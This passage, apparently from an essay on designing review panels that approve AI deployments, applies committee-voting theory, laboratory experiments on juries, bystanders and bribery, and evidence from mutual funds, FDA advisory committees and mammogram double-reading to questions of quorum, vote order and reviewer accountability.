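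Koriyama and Szentes are more optimistic about large committees. In their model the members also share one goal and pool their findings. Everyone investigates in committees up to a certain size, and in larger ones some members start to rely on others. The best committee exceeds that size by at most one member. But any committee larger than the best one, even in its worst equilibrium, does better than a committee two members smaller than the best one. An organisation unsure of the right size would then lose little by choosing a large panel.

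This reassurance doesn't extend to the running example, in which every result is either good or bad. The proof requires the value of each extra result to shrink in a regular way, and Koriyama and Szentes show that yes-or-no results break this condition. At a loss ratio of 5, one good result favors safety by a factor of only 4.5, so it can't justify approval by itself. If Ana expects nobody else to investigate, her investigation is worthless, and the whole panel may do nothing and refuse everything. The condition does hold when results vary smoothly in strength and are precise enough. Results that vary in strength are arguably closer to a real review, where one person may have slight doubts and another may have found something alarming.

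Koriyama and Szentes's result also assumes that an investigation has a fixed cost. In Martinelli's 2006 model, which they discuss, members can improve their accuracy slightly with almost no effort, and large committees then approach perfect decisions because many small efforts add up. Koriyama and Szentes reply that most investigations take some effort before they reveal anything, just as a juror has to sit through the trial. For AI deployments the fixed cost is probably large, since a reviewer needs access to the model and time to learn how it behaves before any test is informative.

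An organisation can reduce free-riding by assigning the work. If five of the twelve reviewers know that the investigation is their job, the panel does as well as a panel of five. The organisation can also pay for accuracy. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, study rewards for committee members who can buy more accurate information at an increasing cost, and find that a small committee is most likely to choose correctly.

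Gerardi and Yariv (2004), in *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, find that the best procedure for motivating members to investigate may have to use their findings imperfectly. For example, a panel might announce that it will refuse any system unless every assigned reviewer has reported, even if the reports it already has are strong enough to approve the system. Koriyama and Szentes doubt that most committees could keep to such a rule once they had seen the evidence.

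Disagreement can also lead reviewers to gather more information, as Zhao (2018) finds for more polarised committees under a fixed voting rule in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*. The best committee in this model requires unanimity and has one decisive voter who leans moderately towards one decision, with colleagues strongly opposed to that voter who supply evidence. But Oraiopoulos and Kavadias, in *Is Diversity (Un)Biased?*, find that executive committees deciding on projects such as drug trials make more wrongful approvals and more wrongful rejections when members value a project differently. The effect is stronger when the information is more reliable.

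In the project-committee model, each member receives a finding without effort, so differing preferences can only distort how members use it. In Zhao's model, members have to gather their own findings. An organisation whose reviewers mostly read finished test reports should therefore worry more about distortion, while one that relies on reviewers to look for problems has more use for an opponent. Oraiopoulos and Kavadias also distinguish differing values from differing interpretations of the evidence. Differing interpretations can help, because they tend to counteract whichever error would do the project more harm.

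### Following earlier verdicts

When reviewers vote openly one after another, later reviewers can learn from the earlier votes. Two 1992 papers, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by Abhijit Banerjee and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how this can go wrong. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not why. At some point the earlier choices outweigh anything a single person could find out, so everyone after that sensibly ignores their own information and copies. In this situation, called an information cascade, the copied choices add no evidence and the group stops learning.

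Suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally common, both errors are equally bad, and each reviewer's finding is right with probability *p*. Reviewers who are torn follow their own finding. A cascade then starts as soon as one verdict is two votes ahead. Starting from a tie, the next two reviewers are both right with probability *p*², both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², and otherwise restore the tie. The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong verdict is therefore

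(1 − *p*)² ÷ [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

which is 5.9 percent when *p* is 0.8. If torn reviewers toss a coin instead, it rises to 14 percent. Extra reviewers can't lower either figure once a cascade has begun.

The table compares majority votes by reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time, with torn reviewers following their own findings.

| Reviewers | Correct when earlier votes are hidden | Correct when earlier votes are visible |
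| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Very many | near 100% | 94.1% |

Letting reviewers see earlier votes doesn't increase errors on a panel of three, because once two votes agree the third can't change the majority. On a panel of eleven, it makes errors about five times as common. It also makes a unanimous record misleading. If eleven reviewers in a row approve, only the first two votes give an outsider any information about safety, and together they multiply the odds that the deployment is safe by 16.

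Cascades depend on reviewers seeing verdicts without the evidence behind them. If each reviewer passed on her full findings, the last one could weigh everything the group had learned. Passing on only a verdict is the worst arrangement in this model, because it leads later reviewers to copy earlier verdicts without giving them the information to correct an early mistake.

### When order makes no difference

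Reviewers in a cascade each want their own verdict to be right, but a reviewer who cares only about the panel's decision has less reason to copy earlier votes. Suppose Ana votes fifth under the eight-of-twelve rule, after four colleagues have approved. Her vote will matter only if exactly seven of the other eleven reviewers approve. In that case, the order of the votes doesn't change the evidence, so she should still vote according to her own findings, provided that the others do the same.

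Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved a general version of this in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (2000). The symmetric, informative equilibria of a simultaneous vote remain equilibria when people vote in any order and see the earlier votes. Strategic voters already choose as if their own vote will decide the outcome, which implies how the other votes split, so seeing the earlier votes gives them no reason to change. Under unanimity, essentially all the equilibria are the same whatever the order. Under other rules, sequential voting can have additional equilibria, so the proof shows only that panels can avoid herding.

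Which theory fits a deployment review depends on what the reviewers care about. If a company judges reviewers by how often their verdicts match the final decision or their colleagues' views, they have reason to copy the votes they can see. If they care only about whether the company releases something dangerous, visible votes should do less harm. Most reviewers probably care about both, which is a reason to hide the votes until everyone has voted.

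Hiding votes is harder in a strict chain, because anyone asked to review a system knows that everyone before them approved it. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, Chloe, in third place, sees 733 systems, of which only 4 are unsafe, or about one in 183. She may therefore stop looking carefully. If she approves everything, the share of unsafe systems that get through rises from 0.8 to 4 percent. Ana can slacken too, because she expects Ben and Chloe to catch what she misses. If Ana and Chloe both approve without looking, the chain is no better than Ben alone. Christensen and colleagues cite work by Swank and Visser on this kind of free-riding in sequential structures.

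A company could let all three reviewers examine every system without learning one another's verdicts, but later reviewers would then have to examine systems that a chain would have stopped earlier. Sending Chloe a random fifth of the refused systems, unmarked, would require fewer extra reviews. Those systems would stay refused even if she approved them. She would have about 53 more systems to review, and one in 34 of the systems she reviewed would be unsafe instead of one in 183.

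## Experiments with people: voting rules, order and responsibility

Researchers can test these predictions by giving groups a problem with a known answer and changing only the voting rule. The usual problem uses two jars, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. One jar is chosen at random, each person privately draws a ball from it, and the group votes on which jar it is. The draws represent the evidence reviewers collect. If the group votes for the wrong jar, the error corresponds to a wrongful approval or a wrongful refusal, depending on which jar was chosen.

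Most participants in these experiments are students who earn a few dollars or euros. The experiments are good for testing whether people behave differently under different rules, because researchers assign the rules at random and change nothing else. But they don't give good estimates of the error rates of professional reviewers, who spend weeks on a case, know their colleagues and have careers at stake.

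### Unanimity in laboratory juries

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority, because jurors with doubts vote to convict anyway. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) with groups of three and six people. Each person saw a ball drawn from the group's jar, and the ball matched the jar's colour 70 percent of the time. The group then voted on which jar it had. A "conviction", which corresponds to an approval, required either a majority or a unanimous vote.

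With these numbers, the theory predicts that a juror under unanimity whose ball points to innocence will still vote to convict 31 percent of the time in a group of three and 65 percent in a group of six. Participants did so 36 percent of the time in groups of three and 48 percent in groups of six. Under majority rule, which gives jurors no reason to vote against their own ball, they voted against it much less often. People reacted to the rule in the direction the theory predicts, but less strongly than predicted in the larger group.

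The table gives the results for six jurors with different voting habits, assuming that anyone whose ball points to guilt votes to convict.

| Rule and voting habit | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four of six, everyone follows their own ball | 7.0% | 74.4% |
| Unanimity, everyone follows their own ball | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Unanimity, doubters convict 65% of the time (theory) | 18.6% | 51.5% |
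| Unanimity, doubters convict 48% of the time (as observed) | 6.6% | 36.1% |

If doubters voted to convict as often as the theory predicts, unanimity would convict innocent people more than twice as often as a four-of-six rule. At the rate observed in the experiment, the two rules would convict innocent people about equally often. The laboratory juries actually convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain their data with a model in which people also make random mistakes. Under unanimity, a single vote to acquit blocks a conviction, so random mistakes mostly lead to acquittals, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

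Unanimity therefore reduced the error it is meant to prevent, but the table shows that only about half as many guilty defendants were convicted under unanimity as under the four-of-six rule. A deployment review that rejected safe systems as often as unanimity failed to convict guilty defendants would refuse nearly two thirds of them.

Participants in the earlier experiments knew the exact odds that a ball matched its jar, which reviewers of AI systems never know. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) ran a jury experiment without giving any probabilities, and people still adjusted their votes to the voting rule much as they had in the earlier experiments. People seem not to need a formula to see that under unanimity their vote matters only if everyone else votes yes.

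### Talking before the vote

Guarnaschelli and colleagues also let some juries hold a straw poll before voting. Most jurors reported their ball truthfully and then voted for whatever the poll supported, as Coughlan had expected unanimous juries to do.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared group decisions made with and without free discussion. In some groups everyone wanted the correct answer, while in others members had conflicting interests, which gave some of them a reason to lie. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. With discussion, the differences were much smaller and decisions improved under every rule. Members usually told the whole group truthfully what they had drawn.

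In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theory, people whose standards differ from their colleagues' have reason to misreport what they found. Laboratory participants seem to misreport less than they could. However, they are reporting whether a ball is red or blue, so any misreport is an outright lie. Their honesty may not carry over to the parts of a review that depend on judgment.

Unanimity may even encourage honesty. Under majority rule, a member with a personal reason to vote one way, such as a moral objection to the other option, can vote that way and rely on colleagues to get the decision right. When experimenters gave committee members such a bias, they were more truthful under unanimity than under majority rule, responded more to what others told them and were more likely to reach the best decision. Laboratory experiments have so far given little support to the theoretical concern that unanimity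 makes people less honest.

### Voting in turn

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory of information cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students took turns looking at a ball drawn from one of two urns and publicly guessing which urn was being used. A ball pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time. If the first two guesses agreed, a third student whose ball suggested the other urn was more likely to be right by copying them. Such cascades formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

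Later work suggests that people are less inclined to follow others than earlier experiments indicated. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments and identified the situations in which people would have earned more by following others than by trusting their own draw. In those situations, people gave too much weight to their own evidence and earned only 53 percent of what was available, hardly more than they would have by choosing at random.

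That stubbornness costs the individual money but helps the group, because later people can learn from a guess that still reflects a private draw. A large panel of people who can see earlier votes would therefore probably do better than the cascade model predicts, but worse than if the votes were hidden.

In cascade experiments each person is paid for their own guess, whereas a committee makes one decision together. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* compares simultaneous and sequential voting in juries, under both majority rule and unanimity. Participants voted differently when they could see earlier votes, and they drew conclusions from those votes, though not uniformly. According to Dekel and Piccione's theorem, strategic jurors have no reason to change their votes in this situation. The result is a reason not to rely on the theorem when deciding whether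 reviewers should see one another's verdicts.

The running vote count can also affect how people vote. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, found that people are more likely to cast a particular vote when it would decide the outcome for their group. The pattern appeared in experiments and in the records of real juries in Louisiana, so this is one of the few findings here based partly on real cases. Those votes were about punishment, so it's uncertain whether the same applies to approvals. But when a release is one vote short of its quorum, the next reviewer knows that a yes would finish the process and a no would prolong it.

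### When somebody else could act

Research on diffusion of responsibility began with emergencies. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the other participants, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62 percent when students thought one other person was listening, and to 31 percent when they thought four others were.

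These percentages give the chance that any one person acts, but the victim needs only one of them to do so. If five real listeners had each sought help independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.69^5, or 84 percent. For two listeners the figure is 86 percent. So the extra listeners made each person much less likely to act but left the victim's chance of getting help about the same.

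The same amount of slacking would cancel the benefit of a review panel. In the running example, a lone reviewer catches 80 percent of unsafe systems. Suppose three reviewers relax until the chance that at least one of them catches the problem falls to 80 percent. Each then catches only about 42 percent of unsafe systems. A unanimity rule now approves 20 percent of unsafe systems instead of 0.8 percent, the same share as the lone reviewer. A two-of-three rule approves 63 percent, because two reviewers must notice the problem to block approval.

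*The Bystander-Effect* (Peter Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 people. On average, people helped less when others were present, but the effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous, when an attacker was present or when helping carried a physical risk. A dangerous emergency is easier to recognise, and other bystanders can provide physical support. The effect was also weaker among people who weren't strangers.

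Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, watched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and the chance of this rose with the number of people present. This is consistent with the laboratory results, since each individual can become less likely to help while the chance that somebody helps goes up.

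A deployment review is more like the ambiguous emergencies than the street fights. A worrying test result may have an innocent explanation, any harm is months away, and the colleague who knows most about it may appear unconcerned. But reviewers know one another and are assigned to look for problems, whereas Darley and Latané's students had no duty to watch for seizures.

Experiments on shared monitoring more closely resemble a review. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) explains that safety-critical workplaces typically have more than one person monitor an automated system to increase reliability. When experimenters made two people jointly responsible for cross-checking automation, each checked significantly less than people who worked alone. The two partners' combined number of checks was not significantly higher than that of one person working alone.

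People can also relax when the other checker is a machine. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some believed a robot had already inspected the boards. Towards the end, when the robot missed some defects, these students found 3.3 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. They had spent as long looking and covered as much of each board, so the difference wouldn't have shown up in a log of review times.

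### Two different excuses

A reviewer who has found a danger may still approve a deployment, reasoning that one vote makes no difference. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied this excuse by offering 252 people, mostly students, a choice between receiving ten euros and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the study, though participants learned this only afterwards.

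Among people who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight about eight mice, knowing that all eight would die if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6 percent of members took it, and every group's mice died.

Most of the extra deaths came from the rule and would have happened without any change in behaviour. The rule is a polyarchy for harm, since one person's consent is enough. Even if members had taken the money only 46 percent of the time, all eight would have refused in 0.54^8, or 0.7 percent, of groups. The psychological effect is the rise from 46.0 to 58.6 percent in how often members took the money. The less likely they thought it was that all seven others would refuse, the more often they took it.

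Falk and colleagues call this reasoning a "replacement logic", meaning that people excuse what they do because somebody else would have done it anyway. But about 18 percent of the participants who were certain that they couldn't save the mice still refused the money.

A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept ten euros instead of having fifteen donated. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of 120 euros, 58.3 percent kept the money. When the groups played again, knowing how the first round had ended, that share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people deciding alone. The paper's explanation for the rise is that people had overestimated how much their own choice mattered and learned from experience. Members of a review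 board may likewise become more compliant after seeing their objections have no effect.

Falk and colleagues also had 30 groups of eight decide one after another, with each person seeing the earlier choices. In the first round, 32 percent of participants took the money while the donation was still intact, but about 95 percent did once somebody had cancelled it. People who went first in that round behaved much like people deciding alone, and 43.3 percent of them took the money. In the second round, 76.7 percent of those who went first did. Only two of the 30 groups kept their donation in either round.

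In Falk's experiments, harm followed if any one member agreed to it, so these results don't show that unanimity fails. When approval must be unanimous, any reviewer can stop a release, so nobody who approves it can claim that it would have gone ahead anyway. That claim is more plausible under a quorum, where a reviewer may expect enough others to approve.

Under unanimity, a reviewer has a different excuse for approving, which is that someone else could have said no. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) tested a similar situation in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. A student could take $6 and leave another person $1, or give them both $5. Of the students who decided alone, 26 percent chose the unequal split. In another version, where two students decided and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it, 65 percent chose it. At that rate, about 42 percent of randomly matched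 pairs would impose the unequal split, so requiring a second person's consent made the unfair result more common. With only about 20 deciders in each version, the size of the effect is uncertain.

People can also avoid blame by delegating a decision. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one participant either choose between a fair and an unfair split or delegate the choice to another participant, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. Those who lost out could then pay to punish the others. They mainly punished whoever had made the final choice, so participants who delegated were punished less. An executive who expects criticism for a release therefore has a motive to hand the decision to a committee, even one likely to approve it.

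### Two signatures

Many organisations require two people to approve a payment or a contract. This is called the four-eyes principle, and anti-corruption bodies often recommend it. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle with 192 participants in Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

In the experiment, a client could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 points, which was tripled if the official accepted it. The official then decided whether to do the client a favor. The favor gave the client 16 points and took 4 from the official and 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who returned favors could hope for more bribes. The instructions used neutral words and never mentioned corruption.

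In some groups, two officials had to decide jointly. They first voted separately and, if they disagreed, saw each other's vote and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they did not agree after that, the honest option won, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

Officials acting alone completed a corrupt deal 25 percent of the time. If two officials had each gone along independently at that rate, both would have agreed about 6 percent of the time. Pairs actually completed 47 percent of deals when each official received a full bribe, and 42 percent when they had to split one.

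The officials' first votes show where the increase came from.

| | Each official gets a full bribe | Officials split the bribe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both voted for the corrupt deal at once | 24% | 22% |
| Disagreed at first, then completed the deal | 23% | 20% |
| Disagreed at first, and the deal failed | 9% | 18% |
| Both rejected the deal at once | 44% | 40% |

If a first refusal had been final, the pairs would have completed 24 or 22 percent of deals, about the same as a single official, though they might have voted differently if they had known that the first vote would count. Under that rule, the second signature would have made little difference, instead of cutting corruption to 6 percent. The rest of the corrupt deals went ahead because an official with a veto gave way.

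The messages suggest why. Of the 132 statements Schikora sorted, only about one in eight mentioned the harm to others, while more than half argued for whatever would bring in the most money. When somebody did mention the harm, a colleague usually argued for cooperating with the client, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs were also better than individuals at getting larger bribes. They rewarded generous offers more reliably and tended to turn down small ones.

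Discussion helped Goeree and Yariv's groups find the right answer and Schikora's officials profit from a corrupt deal. It probably makes a group better at pursuing whatever its members want. In Schikora's experiment, both officials gained from the deal and nobody could catch them. The result is a strong warning about two executives who both gain from a release, but it is much less relevant to a second reviewer with no stake in it.

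Other laboratory results on the four-eyes principle are mixed. When two people had to decide on the briber's side instead, the rule made no difference to bribes in a single round but reduced them when the game was repeated. In experiments where participants could earn more by lying about a dice roll, groups of two lied at least as much as individuals, even when one of the two was told to monitor the other and was paid separately for it.

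### Making reviewers answerable

The simplest remedy for diffused responsibility is to give the job to a particular person. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Thomas Moriarty tested this on a New York beach. An experimenter sat near a stranger, asked them either to keep an eye on a radio or for something trivial, and then walked away. When an accomplice took the radio, 95 percent of those who had agreed to watch it tried to stop the theft, compared with 20 percent of the others. This suggests that a review panel should name one person to answer for each hazard, instead of making everyone responsible for all of them.

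A named reviewer may still approve something harmful if nobody will find out. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor might detect, report and penalise it, because people expected the monitor to expose them. The sample was much larger and more varied than those in the student experiments, but the experiment concerned deliberate wrongdoing. Fear of exposure may have less effect on a reviewer who has honestly missed something.

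The threat of exposure may also explain why this monitor worked when the one in the dice experiments did not. A monitor whom nobody expects to report anything may have little effect. In the dice experiments, asking people to swear an oath of honesty reduced lying more than adding either a second person or a monitor did. An oath would be very easy for a review board to adopt, though it's unclear how long its effect would last once signing it became routine.

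Requiring people to justify their decisions can improve their judgment, but only under fairly narrow conditions. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares more about the decision process than the outcome.

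Accountability can backfire when those conditions don't hold. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards that view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend their position. Accountability therefore favors approval when a reviewer must justify a refusal to a chief executive who is eager to launch, or when a reviewer signs first and writes the reasons later.

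Lerner and Tetlock's conditions imply that an organisation should tell reviewers at the start that an informed outsider will read their reasoning, and should collect each reviewer's written reasons before the group meets or a senior manager expresses a view. The outsider should examine approvals as closely as refusals, because a reviewer who has to explain only refusals can avoid the work by approving.

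## Records from institutions that approve risky things

Reviewers at regulators, hospitals and investment funds are professionals, and lives or large sums depend on what they decide. They may wait months or years to learn whether they were right, whereas students guessing the colour of a jar in an experiment can find out within the hour. The institutions' records are weaker evidence than the experiments in one respect, because nobody assigned the approval rules at random. A fund or hospital that uses one rule may differ from the others in ways that also affect its mistakes.

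### Mutual funds

Csaszar tested the Sah-Stiglitz model on 153,457 stock-buying decisions that 609 American mutual funds made between late 2004 and early 2007. Funds suit the test because they must report their holdings regularly, so an outsider can see both what a manager bought and what the manager passed over. Buying a stock counted as a mistake if it did worse over the next quarter than the average stock in the fund's usual range, and passing over a stock counted as a mistake if it did better than that average.

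The research firm Morningstar described how each fund made decisions. One manager decided alone in 324 funds. In 233, several managers had to agree, as in a hierarchy. In the other 52, each of several managers could buy independently, as in a polyarchy.

The polyarchies bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter and the hierarchies 16. As the model predicts, the polyarchies made more bad purchases and missed fewer good ones. These differences remained after Csaszar adjusted for each fund's size, risk and type of investment, and for the size of its parent company. Structure had no detectable effect on mistakes in selling, which fund managers described as a largely automatic process. A hidden trait of the polyarchies is therefore less likely to explain the differences in buying.

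Structure explained less than 1 percent of the variation in either error, and when Csaszar added the two errors together, no structure did better than picking stocks at random. Stock prices are so hard to predict that a manager is barely more likely to buy a good stock than a bad one (*a* is barely larger than *b*), so a voting rule can do little except exchange one error for the other. The study is good evidence that stricter rules shift errors in the predicted direction, but it can't show how much a well-chosen quorum helps when reviewers are skilled.

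Csaszar's study also can't compare a two-of-three rule with unanimity, because fewer than 1 percent of funds required more than one approval but not all of them. Csaszar saw each fund's structure only once, in December 2007, after the purchases, although funds rarely change their structure. When a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree.

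A strict structure can also lose good proposals before anyone votes. Christensen and colleagues cite field research by Reitzig and Maciejovsky, who found that middle managers pass on fewer ideas when the hierarchy around them is steeper. Records of approvals and refusals don't include those ideas. Csaszar mentions that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive. If each of 40 reviewers could stop a proposal and each passed 99 percent of the good ones, about a third of the good proposals would still fail.

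### Voting in turn and voting at once

The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts for advice on its hardest cases. A committee usually has 11 standing members, and guest specialists sometimes join them. It meets in public for a day and votes on questions such as whether a drug is safe, but the agency doesn't have to follow its advice.

Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004, the chairman asked Dr. Katona to start. Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since the change, members have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing a button, and have explained their votes only afterward. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wants to know which expert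 holds which opinion.

The FDA worried mainly that early votes would sway later ones, but voting aloud also let members cast yes votes that meant different things. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s' Advisory Committees*, studied 38 committee votes from the last two and a half years of oral voting. Some members answered yes to a slightly different question from the one the FDA had asked, or qualified their yes so heavily that its meaning was unclear. The same could easily happen in a deployment review, where one reviewer might approve on condition that a safeguard is in place while another simply assumes it is.

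Seventeen of the 38 votes were unanimous. Urfalino and Costa think that most of these experts really agreed and that pressure to conform played a smaller part. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, tried to separate the two explanations using 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. When members voted in turn, the votes on 48 percent of questions were unanimous, compared with 29 percent when they voted simultaneously. Easy questions also produce agreement, so Newham and Midjord built a model that uses the exact order of the votes, with the simultaneous votes as a comparison.

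By one estimate, around half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. About 9 percent of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently without seeing the earlier ones. Temporary members were more easily swayed than standing members.

The model also implies that a member's private evidence pointed the wrong way 20 percent of the time, which happens to match *b* in the running example. But Newham and Midjord inferred this figure mainly from how often members agreed, and didn't check it against what later happened to the drugs. If the same flawed trial misled every member of a committee, the model would classify them as accurate.

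Another explanation for the drop in unanimity is that the new rule changed the discussion before the vote. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou analysed transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016, which included 1,091 votes. After the switch, discussions covered a wider range of topics, members put more of their questions to one another, and speaking time was more equal. They attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to the wider range of topics. They reason that members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own have less reason to question those colleagues during the discussion. If so, some of what looks like herding may result from a less thorough discussion.

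*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* gives another reason to doubt that members simply followed the votes before theirs. On a panel for heart devices, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. But the study covered only votes that had a minority, so it leaves out any case where the whole panel conformed.

### Did the drugs turn out better?

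Chan and Markou also followed new drugs after approval. The FDA can add a boxed warning, its most serious safety warning, to a drug already on sale.

| | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee recommended approval | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Recommended and approved, later withdrawn over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning, received one later | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
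| Approved with a boxed warning, received a stronger one later | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

These committees recommended slightly more drugs, whereas a committee that reduced bad approvals by being stricter would recommend fewer. This is what we would expect if members had better information. No one knows how many good drugs they wrongly opposed, because those drugs rarely reach the market.

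The evidence that the drugs were safer is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only 11 drugs were withdrawn in total, and a gap of this size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. There has also been less time for the newer drugs' dangers to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained large, but there was no reliable change in the other two measures.

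The FDA put a boxed warning on 39 percent of these drugs at approval before the switch and on 53 percent afterwards. Committees may have become better at spotting risks in time for the label, as Chan and Markou believe, or the agency may have become more cautious after Vioxx. Every committee switched at once, so there is no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in those years. Chan and Markou got similar results on voting and discussion when they narrowed the comparison to three years on either side of the switch.

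Hiding votes until everyone has voted takes almost no effort, so I think this evidence is enough to justify doing it in a deployment review, though not to predict that wrongful approvals would fall by half.

Discussion time seems more valuable than any particular rule for ending it. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) models how members learned from presenters' answers at meetings between 2007 and 2020. In its simulations, cutting discussion time generally made recommendations much less accurate. Letting a smaller majority end the discussion helped in some settings and did harm in others, as did replacing the members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions.

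They estimate that seven of fifteen committees would give the right advice more than 80 percent of the time, and that four would do so less than half the time. Each of those four did very well on either good products or bad ones, and badly on the other kind. This was almost entirely because of how members weighed the two errors, and had little to do with the quality of their information. These figures come from the model, not the products' later history, but they suggest that a board with excellent evidence can still perform badly if its members' loss ratios don't suit the task.

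### When the agency overrules its committee

Urfalino and Costa report that the FDA follows its committees about 70 percent of the time. Canen and Iaryczower put the figure at 84 percent, with partial agreement in another 10 percent. Chan and Markou put it at 82 percent when the committee reached a majority and 97 percent when it was unanimous. The studies cover different periods and count different things.

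The FDA is more likely to override a committee's no vote than a yes vote. In Chan and Markou's sample, it approved 215 of the 233 drugs that committees recommended, or 92 percent. Between 2010 and 2021, it declined to approve only 67 percent of the drugs that received a negative vote, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. The best-known override is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 despite clear opposition from its committee. Three advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer had pulled the drug by the start of 2024, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*.

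If someone reversed a third of a two-of-three panel's refusals at random, the share of unsafe systems approved in the running example would rise from 10 to 40 percent, twice the share that a single reviewer approves. The FDA's overrides aren't random, because the agency has its own scientists and can ask a company for more data after the vote. An AI developer whose board is only advisory may have neither safeguard, particularly if the person who can override the board also wants to release the product.

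The agency can also avoid a committee's objection by not asking for its advice. About half of drugs went before a committee in 2010, but only 6 percent did in 2021. Anyone who assesses a review board therefore needs to know who decides which cases it sees, as well as how it votes.

### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast cancer screening allows a more direct comparison of rules, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Telling a woman her mammogram is clear corresponds to an approval, so a missed cancer is a wrongful approval, and recalling a healthy woman for more tests is a wrongful refusal.

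Screening programmes combine the two readings in several ways. If either reader can recall a woman, both must agree to clear her, which is a unanimity rule. Under consensus, readers who disagree discuss the case until they settle it. Under arbitration, a third reader decides when the first two disagree, which makes it a two-of-three quorum.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of records from 33 English centres that used arbitration. The records include each reader's verdict, so they also show how many of the 805,206 women would have been recalled under the other rules.

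| Rule | Women recalled |
| --- | --- |
| First reader decides alone | 4.76% |
| Either reader can recall | 6.19% |
| Disagreements go to arbitration | 4.08% |

The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer women than single reading. In the running example, a two-of-three rule improves on a single reviewer in the same way.

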